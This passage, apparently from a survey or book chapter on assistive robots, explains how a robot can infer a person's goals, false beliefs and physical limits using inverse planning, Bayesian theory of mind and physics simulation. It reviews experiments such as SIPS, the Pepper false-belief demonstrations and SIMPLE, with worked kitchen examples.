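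Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six simulated domains. In one, a person made breakfast, lunch or dinner in a kitchen, and the observer saw only which objects they took and which appliances they used. Given half of the plan's actions, the method always ranked the right meal as the most likely, though sometimes tied with another. This took 219 seconds on average with a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, and 0.7 seconds with one that stops at the first plan it finds. In another domain, the goal was to spell one of 20 possible words with blocks. Given half the actions, the faster planner put the right word at the top in only 54% of problems. The slower planner always did, but it took about 24 minutes.

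A robot can use this method even when its observations have gaps, such as when it misses several actions because the person is behind the fridge door. But the method treats the observations as one finished batch, so each time a new action arrives, the robot has to solve two planning problems again for every goal, or 40 problems for 20 goals. The method also fails when a person makes a mistake that puts their goal out of reach, which is an important case for assistance. No plan containing that mistake achieves the goal, so the cost of fitting the observations becomes infinite and the person's actual goal gets a probability of zero.

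### What many demonstrations reveal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, according to how good or bad it is for the person. It can describe a destination, but also trade-offs, such as how much farther somebody will walk to keep their feet dry.

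Suppose the shortest way to the mug crosses a wet patch of floor, and in every recording the person takes two extra steps to avoid it. If they are choosing the best route, they must dislike crossing the patch at least as much as walking two extra steps. The recordings would look the same whether they disliked it as much as 3 extra steps or 300. On another day, the only dry route is six steps longer, and the person walks through the water. Their dislike of crossing the patch must therefore be equivalent to between two and six extra steps. A robot can narrow down a reward function in this way from many demonstrations in varied circumstances, but not from a single trip to the mug.

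Some ambiguity remains however many recordings there are. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour earns as much more reward than the alternatives as possible.

The ambiguity may not matter for a robot that only has to do the same task as the demonstrator. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) treated the unknown reward as a weighted sum of known features, which suits tasks like driving, where it is hard to specify how to weigh speed against safety. They proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A robot that copies the detour can act the same way whether the person's penalty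 for crossing the wet patch is 3 or 300, but the difference matters a great deal when a helper robot must decide whether to stop its other work and mop the floor.

This kind of learning is slower than the kitchen scene calls for. Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey of the field gives the example of using existing recordings of cars on motorway entry ramps to learn how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. The kitchen robot already has the costs, one per step, and a short list of destinations. It needs to work out which destination this person has in mind before they get there. The robot could combine the two kinds of inference by learning the cost of wet floors from a month of recordings, then using that cost to interpret this morning's two steps.

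### Following a person who plans as they go

Few people plan all of breakfast before they start making it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models the observed person as someone who plans a little way ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

A search budget limits how far ahead the person thinks. It is the number of states the person considers before giving up, and the model draws it at random each time, so that middling budgets are more common than very short or very long ones. With the settings in the team's main tests, it averages 38 states. The person chooses which state to consider next with probability

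$$P(\text{consider } s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to state $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the person adopts the path to the last state considered. The formula looks like the Boltzmann model, but here the randomness affects what a person thinks of and not each step they take. Once the person has a partial plan, they stick to it. A few steps can therefore be strong evidence for a plan, and for the goal behind it.

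The robot can't see the budget or the plan, so it has to consider many possibilities at once. The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm does this with *particles*. Each particle is a weighted guess about the person, made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

Suppose the kitchen robot starts with ten particles for the mug and ten for the plate, all with weight 1 (the numbers are invented). It runs the limited search once for each particle. Nine of the mug plans begin with a step left, as does one plate plan whose search went wrong. The person then steps left. If the designers assume the camera reports the direction correctly 95% of the time, the robot multiplies the weight of each particle that predicted a step left by 0.95 and the weight of every other particle by 0.05. The mug particles now weigh 8.6 in total and the plate particles 1.4, so the probability that the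 person's goal is the mug is 0.86.

Most particles already have a plan that covers the next step, so the robot only has to check their predictions. It runs a new search only for a particle whose plan has run out or doesn't include the current state. SIPS saves time mainly because the robot never works out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

After a while, a few particles carry nearly all the weight, and updating the rest wastes computation. SIPS then resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old one, in which heavier particles are more likely to be copied and the lightest are likely to disappear. This can remove the right goal before the evidence for it arrives. An optional step called rejuvenation guards against this by proposing changes to individual particles. It may replace a particle's goal with one close to the person's current position, or rebuild its plan from about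 the point where the plan stopped matching the person's path. SIPS uses a statistical test to decide whether to accept each change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four simulated domains. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, a player in a maze wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In Block Words, an agent spells one of five words with lettered blocks. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker attempts one of 20 sets of attacks on a group of servers. The team ran SIPS with ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation, and compared it with a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning. That method used the Boltzmann model and had to estimate the value of actions throughout each domain before it could infer anything.

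| Domain | SIPS correct, a quarter of the way through | SIPS correct, three quarters through | Baseline correct, three quarters through | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53% | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74% | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Block Words | 78% | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Intrusion Detection | 65% | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

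The average times include the start-up work. In Taxi, which has only 125 states, the baseline could calculate everything beforehand, and it beat SIPS on speed and late accuracy. With three gems or 20 attacks to choose from, its scores of 33% and 5% are no better than chance, because it ran out of computing time before its values were useful. The team also gave the baseline an unfair advantage by showing it in advance which states would come up. With that help, it overtook SIPS in all four domains by the three-quarter mark, but a robot watching somebody live can't know those states in advance.

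SIPS would be fast enough for some household uses. In the gem maze, it needed 3.3 seconds to start and 0.7 seconds for each further step. In Intrusion Detection, it needed more than six minutes to start, which may be too slow to help someone make an omelette. It was also less accurate than a designer would want, ranking the wrong gem as most likely about a quarter of the time. In all four domains, SIPS received the facts as symbols, such as "the player has the key", which a household robot would have to extract from camera images.

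Most of the paths in these tests came from the same kind of simulated planner that SIPS assumes, which makes the goals easier to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also recorded 30 paths from each of five people. Three quarters of the way through these paths, SIPS picked the right goal 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in Block Words. Five people is a small sample, but there was no sign that SIPS's accuracy collapses when the planner is human.

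### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

In the gem maze, a player can get permanently stuck. In one path, the red gem is behind two locked doors. The player uses a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, then reaches the second door and can't open it.

An observer who uses the ordinary Boltzmann model wrongly concludes from this that the player wants something other than the red gem. The model values each action by all its future consequences, and opening that door uses up the key, which makes the red gem unreachable. Opening the door is therefore about the worst move for someone who wants that gem.

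Opening the first door makes sense for a player with a limited search budget. The simulated player estimates distance as if the doors weren't there, so reaching the space behind the first door counts as progress toward the red gem. A short search can easily stop there, before it reaches the second door, for which the player has no key. Many of the particles for the red gem will therefore hold a plan to open the first door, and very few of the particles for other gems will. When the player opens it, probability weight shifts to the red gem.

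In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested which reading is closer to people's own. They showed this path and 15 others to volunteers recruited online, paid them more for putting a higher probability on the true goal, and analysed the answers of 18. The volunteers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the player would never reach it. The limited-planning model inferred the same goal at the same point. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, because only the yellow gem could still be reached without a key.

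Besides limited planning, the model in this study allowed for slips in carrying out a plan, such as a hand sliding off a toy dumbbell, and for temporary confusion about the goal itself. A second experiment, with 27 people in the analysis, used Block Words to test that confusion. In one path, someone who wanted to spell "pear" stacked the blocks as "paer" and later corrected the mistake. Both people and the full model identified "pear" as soon as the four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model rated words like "reap" as more likely, since "reap" takes fewer moves than "pear" to reach from "paer".

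Over all 16 paths in each experiment, the full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than for any of the simpler models. But where slips were the only mistakes, models that allowed only for slips matched people slightly better. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in Block Words, probably because the person had to undo only one or two moves, which random noise can explain. Accounting for limited planning matters most when a mistake is long or can't be undone.

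The earlier work supports this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge ten paths, six of which included detours or failures. SIPS reached a correlation of 0.89 with their judgments. The Boltzmann baseline reached 0.51, even though it was given the states in advance. In one path, the player walked away from a key and then turned back to get it. People took the turn as a sign that the player needed the key for the blue gem. The baseline kept rating the yellow gem as more likely, because it models actions as randomly noisy, which makes undoing a few steps quite likely.

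Alanqary and colleagues also asked their volunteers, after each of the last two paths, whether the player had made a mistake. When the player had, 81% noticed it in the gem maze and 70% in Block Words, but in Block Words they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. It seems that people can infer a goal despite a mistake without being able to say what the mistake was. A robot may be able to do the same, but it will often need to identify the mistake to choose the right kind of help, as the children with the musical toy did.

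## How can a robot tell what a person believes?

The players in the gem maze could see the whole maze, so when they went wrong, they had either planned badly or made a mistake in carrying out the plan. In a kitchen, most things are behind doors and people rely on remembering where they last saw them, so a person can plan perfectly and still walk to the wrong cupboard.

Someone who walks to the left cupboard may want what is in it, or may want something else, such as the salt, and wrongly believe it is there. Almost any goal is consistent with this action if the person has a suitable belief. A robot therefore has to infer the goal and the belief together, rather than the goal first, and it needs an independent estimate of which beliefs the person is likely to hold.

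### The wrong cupboard

Suppose the mug is now in a cupboard four steps to the left and the plate is in a cupboard four steps to the right. The robot gives each goal a prior of 0.5. It also allows a 0.2 chance that a person who wants the plate wrongly believes it is on the left, perhaps because it used to be there. For simplicity, the robot assumes that anyone who wants the mug knows where it is.

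The person takes one step left. With β = 1, that step has a probability of 0.88 for someone who thinks the object they want is on the left, and 0.12 for someone who thinks it is on the right. The person then opens the left cupboard, sees the mug and leaves it there. Let that have a probability of 0.95 for someone who expected to find the plate and 0.05 for anyone else. Multiplying and rescaling at each stage gives these probabilities:

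| Explanation | At the start | After one step left | After leaving the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the mug | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Wants the plate and knows where it is | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Wants the plate and thinks it is on the left | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The table leaves out the other three steps to the cupboard. Including them would almost rule out the hypothesis that the person knows where the plate is, but it would raise the final 0.77 only to 0.79.

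A robot that ignored beliefs would compare only the two goals and assign the mug goal a probability of 0.88 after the first step. In its model, leaving the mug behind is equally unlikely under both goals, so that probability would not change. The robot might then hand the person the mug they had just refused.

The robot that considers beliefs reaches the right answer only after the person has looked in the left cupboard. If there are only two cupboards, the person now knows that the plate is in the other one. Speaking would have helped during the walk, when the robot gave the false belief a probability of only 0.15.

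Other evidence can help the robot sooner. Suppose it saw somebody move the plate from left to right while this person was out. It therefore raises the chance that the person has a false belief, if they want the plate, from 0.2 to 0.9. After the person takes one step left, the robot assigns a probability of 0.52 to their wanting the mug and 0.47 to their wanting the plate and having a false belief about where it is. The step now hardly distinguishes the two goals, because either would take the person left, but the robot has a good reason to mention where the plate is.

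### From seeing to believing to acting

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of someone who acts without seeing everything. Like the planning models in the previous section, it has states, actions and costs or rewards. It adds *observations*, which are what the person perceives, and the probability of each observation in each state. The person no longer knows the state for certain. Their belief $b$ is a probability for every state they consider possible, and they update it after taking an action $a$ and observing $o$:

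$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts how the action changes the world, and the term in front of it corrects that prediction with what the person sees.

A person who wants a mug might think there is a 70% chance that it is in the left cupboard and a 30% chance that it is in the right one. The left cupboard's door is ajar, and the person can see half the shelf, with no mug on it. If the mug were in the left cupboard, the person would have a 50% chance of not seeing it. If it were in the right cupboard, they would certainly not see it. Multiplying each belief by the chance of not seeing the mug gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the left cupboard and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for the right, so the person's confidence in the left cupboard falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%.

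The person then chooses an action by the Boltzmann model, with values that depend on their belief instead of the true state. Looking in the wrong cupboard first adds eight steps. Before the glimpse, starting left saves two steps on average, so the person steps left with probability 0.88. Afterwards it saves only about 0.6 of a step, and the probability falls to 0.65. An uncertain person's movements are weaker evidence of their goal, so a robot that assumes everyone is certain will be too confident about the goal it infers.

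The robot has to run this process in reverse. It sees the person's actions but not what they noticed or what they concluded from it. For a single action, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give a joint posterior, which in the notation used here is

$$P(g, b_0, b_1, o, s \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b_1, g)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(g, b_0, s)$$

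The last term is the prior for the person's goal $g$, their initial belief $b_0$ and the state of the world $s$. The other terms are the probabilities that the person sees $o$ in that state, that seeing it changes their belief to $b_1$, and that someone with that belief and goal takes action $a$. To find the probability of a goal alone, the robot adds up the probabilities of every combination that contains it. In the table above, the final probability that the person wants the plate is 0.02 + 0.77, or about 0.8.

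Using the formula, a robot can reason about a belief forwards from what the person could see, as it did when somebody moved the plate, and backwards from what the person does, as it did when they left the mug. Each inference can make up for gaps in the other.

Inferring beliefs this way takes a lot of computation, because a planner for a POMDP has to consider what to do under every belief the person might come to hold. Finding the best plan is intractable in general. Baker and colleagues used approximate planners on small maps, and they note that modern ones can handle problems with millions of states.

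### A student looking for lunch

Chris Baker led both the 2017 study and the earlier one about aliens in a maze, in which the aliens could see everything. In the 2017 study, a student leaves his office to find lunch on a campus where food trucks can park in two spots. Three trucks sometimes come, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, so at least one is always missing. The student can see the near spot from his door, but a building hides the far one.

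In one animation, the Korean truck is in the near spot. The student walks past it and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this inferred that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, so a robot that considered only the objects in front of it as possible goals could not make this inference.

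The analysis covered 73 animations and 16 people from an MIT volunteer pool. The volunteers rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with their full model and three simpler ones. One assumed that the student always knew where every truck was. Another assumed that walking took no effort. The third converted his movements towards or away from each spot directly into ratings, without representing his beliefs or desires.

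In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online had to infer where three food carts were by watching someone who could see them. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case, he looked at the north spot, walked on to the west spot, then came back and ate at the north one. He would not have walked on from an open Afghan cart, and he would not have settled for the Colombian cart with a spot still unchecked. So the Burmese cart must have been in the north and the Afghan cart in the west, closed. Most people reached this conclusion, and so did the full model. A household robot could use the same reasoning to infer what is in a cupboard that its camera can't see into.

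The table shows how closely each model matched people's judgments, using scenarios that Baker and colleagues had held back when fitting the models.

| Model | What the student likes | What the student believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

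The model in which the student knows everything did badly on desires as well as beliefs. A student who already knew the Mexican truck was absent would have had no reason to walk around the building, so this model has to treat that walk, the most informative part of the path, as noise.

The movement rule matched people's judgments about beliefs almost exactly as well as the full model did. This challenges the idea that a robot needs a POMDP to detect that a person is mistaken. But Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights to people's ratings to get that result, and 48 new weights for the cart experiment. The rule's predictions about beliefs also fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation within them. A rule like this might be enough to detect that someone has gone to the wrong place, but it was the worst of the four at inferring what they wanted instead.

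The 0.91 correlation for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between types of animation. The 73 animations fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back", and people's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with those ratings. They had also left out five animations in which the student took an irrational path, though people in real kitchens will sometimes take such paths.

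### Putting a belief into words

A robot may need to connect what it infers about a person's beliefs with what people say about them. Someone might tell it, "He thinks the plate is still on the left," or ask whether he does. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to test such statements against a person's actions.

A language model translates a statement about the person's beliefs into a logical formula. Inverse planning gives a probability to each combination of goal and belief that might explain the person's actions. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the formula is true. In the cupboard example, "the person believes the plate is on the left" is true if the person wants the plate and is mistaken about where it is, which has a probability of 0.77. It may also be true if the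 person wants the mug, which has a probability of 0.2. If someone who wants the mug would be wrong about the plate 20% of the time, that adds 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, for a total of 0.81.

Ying and colleagues tried this on the maze with keys, doors and gems, this time with the keys hidden in boxes. The player knew what was in each box, but the observer did not. If the player needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, the statement "The player believes that there is a blue key in box 1" becomes very unlikely. In the study, 100 people each rated goals and statements for nine of 18 mazes. Some statements were more complicated, with "not", "and" or "or".

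The best version of the model had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings of the statements and 0.93 with their judgments about goals. A simpler model assumed that players always move physically closer to the gem they want. Its correlations were only 0.17 for goals and at most 0.19 for statements, because it couldn't account for players walking away from a gem to fetch a key.

People's ratings apparently measured how strongly the actions supported each statement, which is not quite the same as how probable the statement was. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more possible arrangements than "there is a red key in box 1", so it should start with a higher probability, but people seemed to ignore this. The version that best fitted their ratings gave every statement an even chance at the start. Applied to the plate, it would give the statement 0.95 instead of 0.81, because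 it ignores that only one person in five is wrong about the plate to begin with. A robot trained on such ratings might therefore be too quick to conclude that somebody holds an unusual belief.

The player in these mazes never held a false belief about a box. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't yet cover false or uncertain beliefs, the kinds a helper most needs to detect.

### Robots that track what people have seen

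*Toward Helpful Robot Teammates* (Gray and Breazeal, 2005) describes a system from the MIT Media Lab that draws on simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by reusing the mental processes that produce their own behaviour. The robot used its own systems for moving, acting and perceiving to simulate the person and infer their goals and knowledge. It could then help to finish an action or point out an object hidden from the person's view. A designer using this approach doesn't have to build a separate model of people, but the approach presumably works less well the more a person's body and senses differ from the robot's.

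Later systems explicitly record who was present when something changed. Many borrow from the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs predicts that Sally will look in the basket when she returns.

Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, staged a false-belief test for Pepper, a humanoid robot. A man put a red ball into one of two boxes. A second man moved it to the other box, either in front of the first man or while he was out of the room. The first man then stood by the original box, which was now empty.

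The searcher's last action was the same both times, but it had opposite interpretations. If he had missed the switch, he probably wanted the ball and was looking in the wrong place, so Pepper pointed to the right box. If he had watched the switch, he knew the ball wasn't there and must have wanted something else, so Pepper said that the searcher wasn't interested in the ball. Pepper identified people with face recognition and used a person detector to check whether the searcher was in view. It updated its estimate of his belief about the ball with a formula like the one above.

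This demonstration used a physical robot and two people acting out their parts, and it did not measure how well the robot helps. The numerical evidence comes from 500 simulated paths, each with eight visits to a box. When the simulated person held a false belief half the time, the model inferred false beliefs about half the time. That is encouraging, but matching proportions do not prove that the model was right on each visit. The model was less reliable when it inferred what the person wanted before they approached a box. In that test, the person wanted the toy half the time, but the model inferred this less than 40% of the time.

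*Where is My Favourite Toy?* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2024) describes a simulated sequel in which a robot inferred which of two toys a character preferred after another character had secretly swapped them. One character goes to the room where it left a skateboard, finds a ball and keeps searching, which suggests that it wants the skateboard. The model's estimates mostly agreed with the beliefs that the researchers had written into the story, though in one case the model attributed a belief to the character too early. The method estimates each belief from the whole path, including later moves, which is useful for explaining behaviour afterwards, but a robot that has to help during the task doesn't yet have those later moves.

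### Telling Alice where the bowl is

Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, also used Pepper, but with logic instead of probabilities. In their kitchen example, Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves. Bob moves it to cabinet 2 and leaves too. Pepper now records both that the bowl is in cabinet 2 and that Alice believes it is in cabinet 1. It infers Alice's belief from the rule that people learn the effects of an action in the kitchen only if they are in the kitchen when it happens. According to the paper's technical appendix, some earlier robots used a logic of knowledge, in which whatever a person "knows" has to be true. Such a robot could not represent Alice's mistaken belief.

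When Alice returns and takes out a can of soup, Pepper compares her possible goals, such as making soup or coffee, by running a planner twice for each one, much as Ramírez and Geffner did. It concludes that she is making soup and will look for the bowl in cabinet 1. Because it knows her plan will fail, it searches for an action that will make their beliefs about the plan agree. It can tell her, "If you're looking for Bowl1, it's in Cabinet2, not in Cabinet1," or it can put the bowl back in cabinet 1.

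The original objective allowed a perverse solution. Pepper could tell Alice that the bowl wasn't in cabinet 1 and then hide it somewhere else. Neither Alice's plan nor Pepper's would then work, and the two would agree on that, but Alice would have no bowl. The team fixed this by requiring at least one plan that Pepper believes will work and believes Alice will also expect to work.

Pepper's cameras estimated where people were and which way they were facing. Rules written for each scenario turned these estimates into one of seven events, such as entering the room or picking something up. In one scenario, the robot assumed that a person had picked up a phone charger if they stood close enough to it. A mistake at this stage would carry over into the record of beliefs. The system records each belief as either present or absent, without a probability to show how uncertain it is.

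The team made videos of the robot Pepper to study how people perceive this kind of help. Pepper isn't dexterous enough to do everything in the videos, so the team staged some of the physical actions. In one video, Pepper leans towards the charger, and the team stopped recording to put the charger in its hand. In another, they closed a door themselves. The videos therefore don't show that Pepper could have given that help by itself.

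### Do people notice?

Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, asked whether people can tell when a robot takes their beliefs into account. Their experiment ran online with a simulated robot and 110 participants from 21 countries, of whom 73% had some experience with robots. Each participant first saw where a ball and a teddy bear lay in a room. Fog then covered the room, and the program swapped the toys. Only after the fog appeared did the robot ask whether to pick up the object on the left or the one on the right first. Each person met one of four robots:

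| The robot considered | What it did |
|---|---|
| Desires and beliefs | Reported that someone had moved the toys, and asked whether to take this one or go to the other |
| Beliefs only | Reported the swap and picked up the toy it had found |
| Desires only | Said it was picking up the object the person had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the place the person had not chosen and said it was picking up the object |

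Participants then rated how well they could understand and predict the robot and whether it had behaved as they expected. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined these ratings into a transparency score. Both robots that considered beliefs scored higher than both that did not. On a similar score for perceived theory of mind, the robot that considered desires and beliefs scored higher than the two that ignored beliefs, and the robot that considered only beliefs scored higher than the one that considered neither. The robot that considered only beliefs and the one that also considered desires did not differ significantly on either score.

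Trust ratings did not follow the same pattern. They were highest for the beliefs-only robot, although the team had predicted that people would trust the most transparent robot most. The beliefs-only robot's ratings differed significantly only from those of the robot that considered neither. These results give little support to the idea that people trust a robot more the better it models people's minds.

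The robots also differed in what they told people, since only the two that considered beliefs mentioned the swap. People may simply have appreciated the information. A robot with no model of anybody's beliefs could have said the same sentence whenever it found the wrong toy, and the researchers had written the explanations in advance. A fairer test would compare a robot that reports every change with one that speaks only when the person is mistaken about something that matters to their goal. In a busy kitchen, people would probably tire of the first robot very quickly.

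The experiment measured impressions, but a helper also has to save people time or prevent errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier sushi-making study that came closer to measuring this. Participants helped by a robot that took their beliefs into account recovered from gaps in their knowledge much sooner than participants who got no information. However, a hidden human operator controlled the robot.

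## What changes when the robot considers what is physically possible?

To interpret an action, a robot has to know what else the person could have done. In the kitchen scene, the person could walk freely in both directions, so a step to the left was good evidence that they wanted the mug. Someone who wanted the plate had a better move and would probably have taken it. If an obstacle or a weak arm rules out that better move, the same step may be little or no evidence that the person wants the mug.

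### A wall in the kitchen

Suppose a wall now blocks the direct way to the plate. The only route takes eight steps: one left, one through a doorway, five to the right along a passage behind the wall, and one more to the plate.

If the person wants the mug, starting with a step left still costs 4 in total and starting with a step right costs 6. If the person wants the plate, the totals are now 8 and 10. The step left is better by 2 in both cases, so with β = 1 the person takes it with probability 0.88 whichever object they want. Seeing that step therefore leaves the probability that they want the mug at 0.5. A robot whose map lacks the wall would raise that probability to 0.88.

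The routes to the mug and the plate separate at the doorway. If the person takes another step left, the robot with the right map assigns a probability of 0.88 to the mug, and if they go through the doorway, it assigns the same probability to the plate. It reaches this confidence one step later than the other robot, but it is much less likely to fetch the wrong thing.

The wall is an easy constraint because the robot can see it and it blocks everybody. Other constraints depend on the person. Someone on foot can get to the plate through a doorway 60 centimetres wide, but most wheelchairs won't fit. *Physical feasibility* covers both cases, and means whether a person can carry out an action given their strength and reach, the objects and the obstacles. SayCan estimated what the robot itself could do, but here the robot has to estimate what somebody else can do.

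### What effort reveals

Babies already take obstacles into account. Liu (2021) describes earlier experiments in which infants expected a character to go around an obstacle but head straight for its goal when nothing was in the way. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose a general explanation in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. From a young age, people assume others choose goals and actions to get as much reward as they can relative to the cost. An observer who assumes this can work out what somebody wants and how competent they are.

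Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, write the assumption as

$$U(A, S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

where $R(S)$ is the reward of reaching a state $S$, $C(A)$ is the cost of the action $A$, and $U$ is the utility that the person tries to maximise. The cost depends on the person as well as the situation. An observer who sees only the action can estimate both hidden quantities together:

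$$P(R, C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid R, C)\; P(R, C)$$

This method is also inverse planning, but the designers no longer fix the cost of actions in advance. The kitchen robot could assign every step a cost of 1, which is reasonable unless the person finds walking painful.

Liu and colleagues tested whether ten-month-olds reason this way. In the first of three experiments, 24 infants watched an animated circle, a square and a triangle. Whenever the square or the triangle jumped and made a noise, the circle turned towards it and a barrier fell between them. The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back from a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a tall one. Then the square and the triangle stood on level ground, equally far from the circle, and the circle went to one of them.

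Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when the circle chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle, so they apparently expected it to prefer the triangle, which it had worked harder to reach. They couldn't have inferred this preference from how often the circle approached each character, because it had approached and refused both equally often.

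The infants might have been responding to height or to the length of the jump, so the team replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness for another 24 infants, and with gaps of different widths for 32 more. Both groups again looked longer when the circle chose the character it had made less effort to reach. Few ten-month-olds can jump over anything, so the infants were not simply remembering how tiring jumping is.

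The refusals matter because they put an upper limit on how much the circle values each shape. If the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to cross, the square is worth between 1 and 2 units to the circle, and the triangle between 2 and 3. Without the refusals, an observer would know only that the square is worth at least 1 and the triangle at least 2, so the square could still be the favourite. A household robot can likewise learn from what people decide is too much trouble.

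Looking times are an indirect measure, and these show only that the infants ranked the two characters. It also isn't clear whether the infants were responding to physical effort alone. Before the gap experiment, they saw a ball roll off each edge and shatter, so a wide gap may have looked dangerous as well as tiring. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants weigh risk or mental effort against reward as they seem to weigh physical effort.

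The same action can be much harder for one person than for another, which makes it difficult in practice for a robot to infer what people want. If it assumes that stairs are as easy for somebody with bad knees as for the average person, it will underestimate how much they wanted whatever they climbed the stairs to get. When they stay downstairs, it will be too quick to conclude that nothing upstairs interests them.

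### Simulating a push

When someone pushes a box that is too heavy for them, the box may creep, stick or swing round, and an observer can learn something from each of these. A single number for effort can't describe this kind of detail. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIMPLE ("SIMulation, Planning, and Local Estimation"), a program that simulates it. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) described a first version of the program.

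SIMPLE interprets short animations in the style of a film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose 1944 study showed that people see social dramas in moving shapes. Two agents, drawn as trapezoids, move around a flat space with walls, a coloured square in each corner, and circles that an agent can grab and move if it is strong enough. An agent's strength is the maximum force it can exert. Each agent sees only what is in its field of view and has one of 36 goals, such as getting the pink circle to the yellow square.

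Suppose the green agent pushes the pink circle towards the yellow square and the circle hardly moves. SIMPLE begins with 15 hypotheses, each specifying a goal for both agents, whether either agent is trying to help or hinder the other, and how strong each agent is. The program favours goals that an agent reached or moved towards, and a small neural network estimates the strengths from the movements. The initial social relations are random.

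SIMPLE then simulates what would happen if each hypothesis were true. Given what each agent has seen so far, a planner chooses a subgoal for it, such as grabbing the pink circle, and then a push or turn that serves that subgoal. A physics engine, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide, works out the result. These steps repeat until the simulation is as long as the animation. With a strong green agent, the simulated circle soon reaches the yellow square, but with a weak one it moves slowly, as it does in the animation.

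The distance between the two trajectories gives the likelihood:

$$P(s^{1:T} \mid h) = \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s^t - \hat{s}^t \rVert\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis, and $s^t$ and $\hat{s}^t$ are where everything is at time $t$ in the animation and the simulation, respectively. β sets how heavily a mismatch counts, and the team used 0.05. If the distances add up to 20 for the weak green agent and 60 for the strong one, the likelihoods are 0.37 and 0.05, which favours the weak agent by about 7 to 1.

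To revise each hypothesis, SIMPLE next picks a stretch of ten time steps, usually where the simulation fits worst, and proposes a new hypothesis based only on the movements in that stretch. A local error is often more informative than the total error. For example, if the simulation departs from the animation only when the red agent arrives and takes hold of the circle, the hypothesis is probably wrong about the red agent. SIMPLE then uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard procedure, to decide whether to replace the old hypothesis with the new one. The algorithm tends to accept changes that improve the fit to the whole animation, but it sometimes accepts a worse fit so that the search doesn't get stuck on the first decent explanation.

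After six rounds, SIMPLE finds the probability of a goal by adding up the weights of all the hypotheses that contain it. An unsuccessful push can raise that probability, because a weak agent that wants the circle moved would push it and fail. Ramírez and Geffner's planning method, by contrast, gave a goal zero probability once the person had made it unreachable.

### How close SIMPLE comes to people

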